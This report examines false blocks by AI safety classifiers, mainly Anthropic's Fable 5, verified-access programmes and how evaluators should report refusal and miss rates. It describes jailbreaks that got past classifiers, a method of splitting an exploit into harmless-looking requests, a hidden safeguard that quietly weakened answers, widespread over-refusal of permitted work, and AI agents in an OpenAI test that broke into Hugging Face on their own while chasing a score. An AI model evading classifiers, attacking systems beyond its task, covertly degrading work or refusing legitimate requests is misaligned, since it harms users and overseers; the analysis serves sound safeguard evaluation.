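| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
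| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, security news | Allow |

Many of the first complaints concerned work in the last category. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the classifiers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that his routine incident-response and forensic work went to Opus 4.8.

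Scientists also complained. Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report described in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, even when he typed only "hello!" The switching may have happened because the classifiers also read stored memory and other text the user didn't type.

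These reports came from people whose work the filters were especially likely to affect, so they don't establish how common false blocks were. Anthropic's definition of a false positive also excludes some legitimate work. For example, it doesn't count blocked requests from a security firm that attacks a client's network with permission, because Anthropic intends to block those requests.

The strictness made Fable 5 hard to misuse. One outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

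### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves out

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions counts every fallback, including correct ones. The Hacker News pointed out that it is therefore an upper bound on total disruption, not a measure of false positives. The figure is also an average over all users, like the refusal rates for Anthropic's earlier jailbreak classifiers, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5's classifiers interrupted biologists and security staff.

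Independent benchmarks show more clearly how much the classifiers blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several evaluators. One of them, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI scored the model twice, once using Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were close, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

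The classifiers must have blocked at least 38% of the test, because each lost point came from a question that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a classifier had blocked Fable 5. These were false blocks, since the exam questions have no harmful purpose.

Agents' Last Exam, which gives AI agents long practical tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change in a separate log, so anyone who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

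| Agents' Last Exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it completed alone | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.5, compared with those tasks | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, combined score | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5, compared with the combined score | 24.0% |

The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% isn't an exact measure of what users lost. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index even though its scores included fallback answers for about 8% of the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

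Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, and later put the rate at 0.01% without a system prompt and 0.59% on Claude.ai. But it measured only the model's trained refusals, with the production classifiers turned off. A biologist who relied on those figures would have expected almost no refusals.

### The safeguard users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people developing advanced AI models, but with this one users were not notified when it was applied. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, rather than hand the requests to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect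 about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But the rule also hindered Anthropic's competitors, so in this case strictness directly served its commercial interest. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should itself stop using it for frontier AI work and give everyone else access.

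Anthropic responded to the protests within a day. On June 10 it promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). But it defended the restriction itself, arguing in part that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

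Critics disagreed about whether making the restriction visible was enough. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had accepted the visible biology and security filters as frustrating but consistent, and objected mainly to the hidden one.

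Hiding a false block removes much of the pressure to fix it. A researcher who received subtly worse code would probably blame the model or their own prompt, so Anthropic would never receive a complaint about the filter. The protest gave users a way to notice and report the rule's mistakes, though it didn't loosen the rule itself. The protest also shows that a safeguard can do a lot of commercial damage while affecting very little traffic.

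### Nineteen days offline

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

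When Anthropic investigated, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But the government had a reason to be cautious, because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with several partners, including Amazon, to draft a severity scale on which a jailbreak starts at zero if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

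Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that the order would slow down people who find and fix software flaws. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor and former White House adviser, thought the government's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

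The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

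Government pressure clearly moved the threshold here. Anthropic accepted more interruptions for programmers, who are among its most important customers, in order to stop behaviour it considered low-risk. In the terms used earlier, its share of the cost of a miss, s, had risen far above 1, because the bypass may have done outsiders almost no harm but left Anthropic without its best model for 19 days.

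### The August biology update

On August 7 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that, in testing, reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

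The 85% covers only biology. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%.

Anthropic gave no miss rate with the 85% figure, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful, and the old classifier blocks all 100,000. A new classifier that blocks 15,000 cuts fallbacks by 85%, whether it catches all ten harmful requests or only two.

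Anthropic said the change both moved the boundary and improved the classifier's ability to tell requests apart. The second claim is plausible, because the launch classifier was barely designed to separate harmless biology from dangerous biology. When a classifier blocks nearly everything, its developer can remove many false blocks without letting much harm through. But without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much protection Anthropic gave up.

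The update came 59 days after launch, which fits Anthropic's claim that waiting would have taken weeks or months. Anthropic had promised from the start to narrow the filters, so complaints alone don't explain the change, though they may have affected its timing. The update first helped people with ordinary health questions, who were the largest group of users and made the least dangerous requests, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to start with them.

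### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Customers' complaints are easier to connect with the September release of Fable 5.1. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios presented the release as an effort to keep customers when people expected Anthropic to file for a stock-market listing.

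Anthropic said Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, described this as a cut in false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks. Axios also reported 85% fewer biology interventions, but this seems to be the August reduction again, since Anthropic said Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

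Part of the fall came from a change in the rules. Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic let everyone use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 adopted the same rule. Fable 5.1 still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. If the Amazon researchers had worked from source code, finding those vulnerabilities would have been permitted by September.

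For cybersecurity, Anthropic published evidence on both kinds of error. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in the test set. They also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, though more than Opus 5's. An automated attacker that could retry after each block did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. These results support the view that the classifiers improved, but a test set on which they already catch nearly everything can't reveal a small increase in misses on harder cases.

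Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. But in four sessions, they split an attack into requests that looked harmless separately, then used a weaker model to help finish the exploit. A classifier that judges each request by itself will struggle to catch this method at any threshold that still allows ordinary programming.

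Fable 5.1 also became somewhat looser on other kinds of harm. Without a system prompt or the production classifiers, it gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. Its over-refusal rate fell from 0.01% to zero. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, the rate of harmful answers stayed at about 0.5%. The difference on Claude.ai is too small to support the explanation that Anthropic mainly fears a visible disaster, which would lead it to treat biology and hacking strictly and everyday harms more loosely.

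By the release of Fable 5.2 in November, the fallback had become a standard part of Anthropic's products, also used for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and advises against using these models for professional biology. Biology requests fall back to Opus 5, but offensive security requests fall back to the older Opus 4.8. An earlier version of the page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, listed attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that could fall back, but Anthropic now blocks them outright.

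Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before Fable has written anything. It says this discourages coordinated attacks, and that it charges in the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest. It evidently measures those rates by subject, but the page doesn't give them. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier may have to pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus 5, which shifts some of the cost of a false block from Anthropic to the user.

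## Looser safeguards for verified users

A developer can also reduce false blocks by offering verified access, which means loosening safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked while leaving the public filter unchanged. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI argues for this approach on the grounds that hacking tools serve both attackers and defenders, so access should depend partly on who is using them and how.

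### How identity changes the probability of harm

Suppose 100,000 people ask a model to write a working exploit for a known software flaw, and 5,000 of them are criminals. Each request then has a 5% probability of harm, so a filter that blocks anything above 1% blocks everyone. Now suppose 60% of the legitimate users have passed an identity check, but only 0.6% of the criminals have.

| | Legitimate users | Criminals | Probability of harm |
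|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 57,000 | 30 | 0.05% |
| Not verified | 38,000 | 4,970 | 11.6% |

With the same 1% threshold, the filter now allows the request from verified users and blocks it from everyone else. This prevents 57,000 false blocks and adds 30 misses, or one miss for every 1,900 false blocks prevented.

When many legitimate users join the programme, requests from the people outside it become more likely to be harmful. Suppose a milder request had a 0.5% probability of harm among the whole public. If the same shares of people verified, that probability would rise to about 1.2% among unverified users, and the filter would start blocking the request. A popular programme can therefore justify stricter treatment of everyone who hasn't joined.

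The benefit also depends on keeping criminals out. If stolen accounts and false papers let 12% of the criminals through instead of 0.6%, 600 of the 57,600 verified users would be criminals. The probability of harm would then be just over 1%, so the filter should block verified users too.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex flags

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk rules. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but didn't give a percentage.

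Programmers soon complained. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying subscriber noticed on February 12 that Codex was much slower, checked the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The subscriber later reported that the rerouting returned even after they had verified their identity. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user quoted a notice in which OpenAI told affected users to verify themselves to regain access to the model and said it planned to add notifications. A commenter on a thread started by usefulposter blamed a bug that OpenAI seemed to have fixed.

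The false flags continued into the spring. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a developer's blog, lists reports from people flagged while reorganising a user interface, entering a machine-learning competition or building a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account. OpenAI staff told one user who complained that the report would help them tune the classifier.

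Verification was a poor remedy for these mistakes. A request to rearrange buttons isn't ambiguous, so the classifier has misclassified it. Checking the user's identity may get them working again, but the customer has to correct the mistake, and it will still affect other users. Verification makes more sense when the classifier has identified the request correctly but the user's purpose is still unclear.

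### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and the company runs a separate programme for biology.

| Programme | Who can join | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, identity and a physical security key | Defensive work with fewer refusals |
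| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised attacks that test defences, and specialised models |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business records, and account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, staff background checks | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
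| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Detailed review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Vetting by Anthropic | Biology research that Anthropic blocks for the public |

Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra as strict for Blue members as for the public. Red members get fewer refusals on those models too, along with GPT-5.6 Cyber. They need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. In the Codex app, the looser setting is off until an approved user switches it on.

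Anthropic asks for much more evidence in its higher tiers. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Even Specialized Access doesn't permit denial-of-service attacks, extortion or the mass destruction of data.

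Access to Claude Mythos, the version of Anthropic's top model with looser safeguards, has widened quickly. In early June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 200. By December, all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program included Mythos 5.2, so an independent bug hunter with Defense Access could use it.

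Biology has its own programme because the same experiment can help develop a cure or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In June Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers while leaving the cybersecurity ones in place. IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says that life scientists can apply. OpenAI offers a similar programme to selected institutions that already have contracts with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

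Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, including life scientists' data. It said in June that it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It also said that it won't train models on the data and that it logs each time an employee views it. The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, although organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is developing a system that would leave the data in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for Daybreak doesn't entitle a customer to have its data deleted immediately.

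### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The system stole login credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Afterwards Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models for its analysis, from providers it doesn't name. The work required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with open weights that Hugging Face could download and run on its own servers. With that model, it finished the analysis in hours rather than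 the days it says such work usually takes.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocks. Cisco Talos, the security research group, writes that changing models delayed the response but gives no figure. Most companies don't have a spare model and staff who know how to run it. Hugging Face estimates that a company that had to use ordinary methods would have needed days instead of hours, possibly while an intruder still held its passwords.

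A false block can do far more harm to an incident responder than to a student with a chemistry question. If a false block does 50 units of harm to a company under attack instead of 1, and a miss still does 99, the probability of misuse needed to justify blocking rises from 1% to 50 / (50 + 99), or about 34%. Verifying users can help the operator identify when to use the higher threshold, as well as making harm less likely.

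The attacker's models had looser safeguards than the defender's. OpenAI (2026) revealed on July 21 that its own models had carried out the break-in during a test. To measure their hacking ability, it had reduced their refusals and left its production classifiers off. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access and encouraged other defenders to apply.

A defender who applies for Defense Access during an attack may get it too late. Anthropic currently aims to review applications in two days, about as long as the weekend in which the intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company.

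People drew different lessons from the incident. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, was harsher. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag their accounts. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American companies shouldn't restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

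### Objections and the developers' replies

The waiting and paperwork involved in verification annoy people who only want to fix their own software. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to find easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer refused to wait days for approval, hand over a passport or give up a data-retention exemption, and instead used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to confirm and repair the flaw.

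Anthropic has addressed some of these concerns. In October it aimed to decide applications within seven business days, and it now aims for two days for Defense Access. An earlier application form, the *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic didn't retain, but some of them can now join and keep that arrangement. Anthropic also says that nobody needs verification for everyday secure coding. The engineer's one-line fix sounds like everyday secure coding, so the block looks like a classifier mistake. Asking for a passport to correct that mistake places a heavy burden on the engineer.

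OpenAI demands more of individuals in one respect, requiring them to buy a physical security key and turn off password logins. They may permanently lose the account if they lose every key and recovery code. These measures make sense because a stolen verified account would be very valuable to a criminal. Anthropic similarly requires members to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude every seven days, and it will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access on December 15.

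Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover authorised attacks, so an independent penetration tester may be worse off than a salaried one doing the same job. Small testing firms without an accreditation or similar credential can qualify with Anthropic if they have a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. A newer firm may still qualify if it has recently received public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Security firms need further approval to use Claude for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model directly.

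Some applicants can't get access by providing better evidence. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers whether somebody could compel a member to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI tells people who fail verification that its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. It once removed some individual Blue members' access because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them.

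Cisco Talos argues that all these restrictions burden defenders while attackers choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. The strength of this argument depends on what the restricted model can do that open-weight models can't. If an open-weight model can write a particular exploit, blocking the request on Claude or GPT prevents little harm and still obstructs defenders. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do. Anthropic argues that biology includes such tasks, because its tests suggest that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. As open-weight models improve, developers would have to keep lifting restrictions on tasks those models can do for the checks to remain worthwhile.

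Verified access also reduces the commercial pressure on a developer to fix false blocks in its public filter. Security professionals are well placed to notice and publicise these blocks, and many of them buy AI tools for large companies. Giving them separate access lets the developer keep their business without loosening the filter for everyone, but students, hobbyists and small firms still face the remaining false blocks.

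### Approval rates and misuse

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither that figure nor Bloomberg's count of 200 organisations with access to Mythos shows how many applicants were turned down. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published an approval rate or a count of verified users caught misusing their access. The 0.6% in the earlier example is therefore a guess, and outsiders can't check whether the real figure is low enough to justify the looser safeguards.

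Approved users still run into false blocks. Both companies warn that their safeguards may stop permitted security work even after verification, but neither says how often this happens.

The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a risk that identity checks don't address. The people running OpenAI's test had permission to use models with reduced refusals, and OpenAI attributes the attack to the models' pursuit of a test score, with no sign that a person intended it. Checking a user's passport and employer makes malicious requests less likely but does much less to prevent an agent from attacking the wrong target on its own. Looser refusals for verified users therefore still need to be combined with monitoring and firm limits on what the agent can reach.

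## How evaluators can report both errors honestly

An accurate error rate can still mislead readers about a safety mechanism, often because the evaluator left out a second number they need to interpret it.

### One number at a time

The simplest fault is to report only one of the two errors. AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on how often they respond harmfully to 12,000 hidden prompts. A chatbot earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules, so one that refused everything would earn it. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* but expects such a system to be an outlier. Total refusal is rare, but refusing a third of harmless requests would not lower a chatbot's grade either.

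The false-block rate can also explain why a filter misses so much. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text filters blocked none of 100 harmful prompts presented as images. The images never reached the filters, so changing the threshold would not have helped. The miss rate alone made the filters look like poor detectors, but they also blocked none of the harmless prompts sent the same way.

Even a pair of error rates describes only one threshold, and may not predict how a classifier will perform at another. Chegini and colleagues tested their reasoning classifier on nine sets of safety data. At its default setting, it caught 89% of the harmful items in one set, HarmBench, and 88% in another, ToxicChat. When they limited false blocks to 5%, it caught 74% in ToxicChat but only 0.4% in HarmBench.

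Sometimes the published rate is not the actual rate at the stated threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecks published results for 21 versions of a guardrail for AI agents. The original software had estimated each error rate by drawing a straight line between two measured thresholds. One version appeared to flag 50% of harmless items, but a count of its decisions showed that it had flagged 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Counting changed the false-block rate for 19 of the 21 versions. Evaluators who publish the raw counts let readers find this kind of mistake.

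### Where the test prompts come from

Evaluators often take harmless and harmful prompts from different sources. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud AI platforms. The results are from before March 10, 2025.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Attacks blocked at input, of 123 |
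|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 |

Platform 2 blocked nearly as many attacks as Platform 3 with far fewer false blocks, but its apparent advantage may depend on which prompts were tested. The harmless prompts came from collections of photography descriptions, encyclopedia questions, maths problems and Python code, while the attacks were jailbreaks that had already worked on a model. The two groups differ in style as well as in danger, so a filter could tell many of them apart by recognising role play. Also, 95 of Platform 3's 131 false blocks were maths questions, so a business whose customers never ask about maths would see a much lower false-block rate from Platform 3.

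Unit 42 also set every filter to its strictest level, which many customers may not use. An attack that passed the filter didn't always succeed, because the model behind it often refused.

An evaluator can also mislead buyers by presenting deliberately difficult prompts as ordinary traffic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* measured how much more often each of two filters blocked harmful text than harmless text. With ordinary harmless prompts, the gap was 87 percentage points for one filter and 80 for the other. With harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, the gaps fell to 22 and 71 points, so the filter that had looked slightly better now looked far worse. A buyer needs both results, because the first applies to most customers and the second to people like nurses and security staff, whose normal work sounds alarming.

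### RefusalBench

Evaluators can make the two error rates comparable by writing harmless and risky versions of the same request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does this for protein design. It contains 47 requests, each written in benign, borderline and dual-use versions that differ only in the target protein, for 141 prompts in all. In one set, the benign target is a human protein that drug developers study, the borderline target is a tuberculosis protein, and the dual-use target is a bacterial toxin. Another 15 prompts openly ask for something harmful, to check whether a model refuses anything at all.

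Weidener and colleagues put each of 141 prompts to 19 models five times in May 2026. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model distinguished risky prompts from benign ones, they used Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts the model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses every risky prompt and no benign ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

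| Model | All 141 refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
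| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Of the 19 models, Kimi ranks first by refusal rate, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok ranks seventh by refusal rate and first on J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of them were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's higher refusal rate added no protection on this test.

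J has its own weakness, because it depends on which prompts evaluators count as risky. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so if they count as risky, some of the refusals that raise a model's J may be false blocks. Gemini refused few of those prompts but nearly all the openly harmful ones. It ranks eighth when the dual-use prompts count as risky, but third on the benchmark's live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, which uses the openly harmful prompts instead.

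A reported refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In their methods, Weidener and colleagues define the main refusal rate as direct refusals plus empty or irrelevant answers. In their results, they instead count direct and indirect refusals, such as answering a safer version of the question. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second. Neither definition includes partly helpful answers, which Gemini gave to 64% of the dual-use prompts.

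### Correct blocks counted as mistakes

A company's total block rate combines false blocks with correct ones. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, was a total of this kind. To separate the two, an evaluator has to specify in advance which users should get answers to which requests.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test for both errors. Experts wrote 542 biology prompts and sorted them into three sets. Models should refuse 249 for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer 144 for anyone.

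Suppose a filter blocks the first two sets and allows the third. It blocks 398 of the 542 prompts, or 73%, whoever sends them. For a member of the public, none of those blocks is false. For a verified researcher, the filter blocks 149 of the 293 prompts that should be answered, a false-block rate of 51%.

### Actions, sessions and customers

A false-block rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. If an agent takes n harmless actions, each with a probability f of a false block, and the blocks are independent, the probability of at least one is

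1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At its published rate of 0.4% per action, auto mode would interrupt about 18% of sessions with 50 checked actions. At a rate of 0.05%, it would interrupt about 2.5%.

| False blocks per action | Sessions of 50 actions interrupted | Users interrupted at least once in 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% |

All three figures in a row describe the same filter. A developer would naturally advertise the first, and a competitor would quote the last.

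In practice, false blocks aren't independent, since an agent may retry a blocked command or work all day on a project that often triggers the filter. At 0.4% per action, a 50-action session has 0.2 false blocks on average. If each interrupted session had four, only 5% of sessions would be interrupted, but those users would be much angrier. Evaluators should count interrupted sessions directly instead of relying on the formula.

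### Too few harmful cases

Harmless examples are easy to collect, so a report may give a precise false-block rate next to a miss rate based on a few dozen cases. Auto mode's 17% miss rate, for example, came from 52 cases. When a filter misses none of n independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, which is nearly 6% for 52 cases. An evaluator needs about 300 cases without a miss to lower that upper limit to 1%.

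Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of network data, where thousands of records may come from one computer or one session. Repeated runs of the same prompt are also related. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 refused openly harmful prompts all 75 times, which gives a 95% range of 95–100% for its refusal rate, but only 15 of the prompts were different. If a model always answers the same prompt the same way, the lower end of the range falls to about 80%.

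The choice of unit can change a result even more when comparing companies. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other companies'. The range was 15 to 30 when they allowed only for repeated prompts, but 6 to 78 when they allowed for the small number of models, four of which were Anthropic's.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models for this in its publication AI 800-3. These models can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions.

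An uncertainty range accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, not for a developer tuning a filter to pass them. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a set of deliberately spoiled results to repair their checks on AI agents' finished work. The repaired checks then accepted none of 209 spoiled results, which implied an error rate of at most 1.8%. When the researchers spoiled the work in new ways, the same checks accepted 23.3% of the spoiled results. Attackers keep inventing new ways to get past safety filters, so an evaluator should hold back fresh cases for each test.

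### The tested system and the deployed one

Small differences in setup can change a refusal rate completely. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, refused 65 of 75 biology prompts with the standard chat formatting and none without it. Its refusals also disappeared when the researchers limited its answers to 80 tokens.

Refusal rates can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative versions on five models. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's two models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited the same safety policy, which suggests that a filter in front of the models made many of the decisions and that testing the models alone would have given different results.

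Updating a model can change a filter's error rates even when the filter stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. An update shifts the internal activations that a probe reads, but the probe's threshold stays the same. The paper classes a probe as damaged if its false-block rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. The second condition is sensible because a fall that customers would welcome may mean the probe has stopped reacting to anything.

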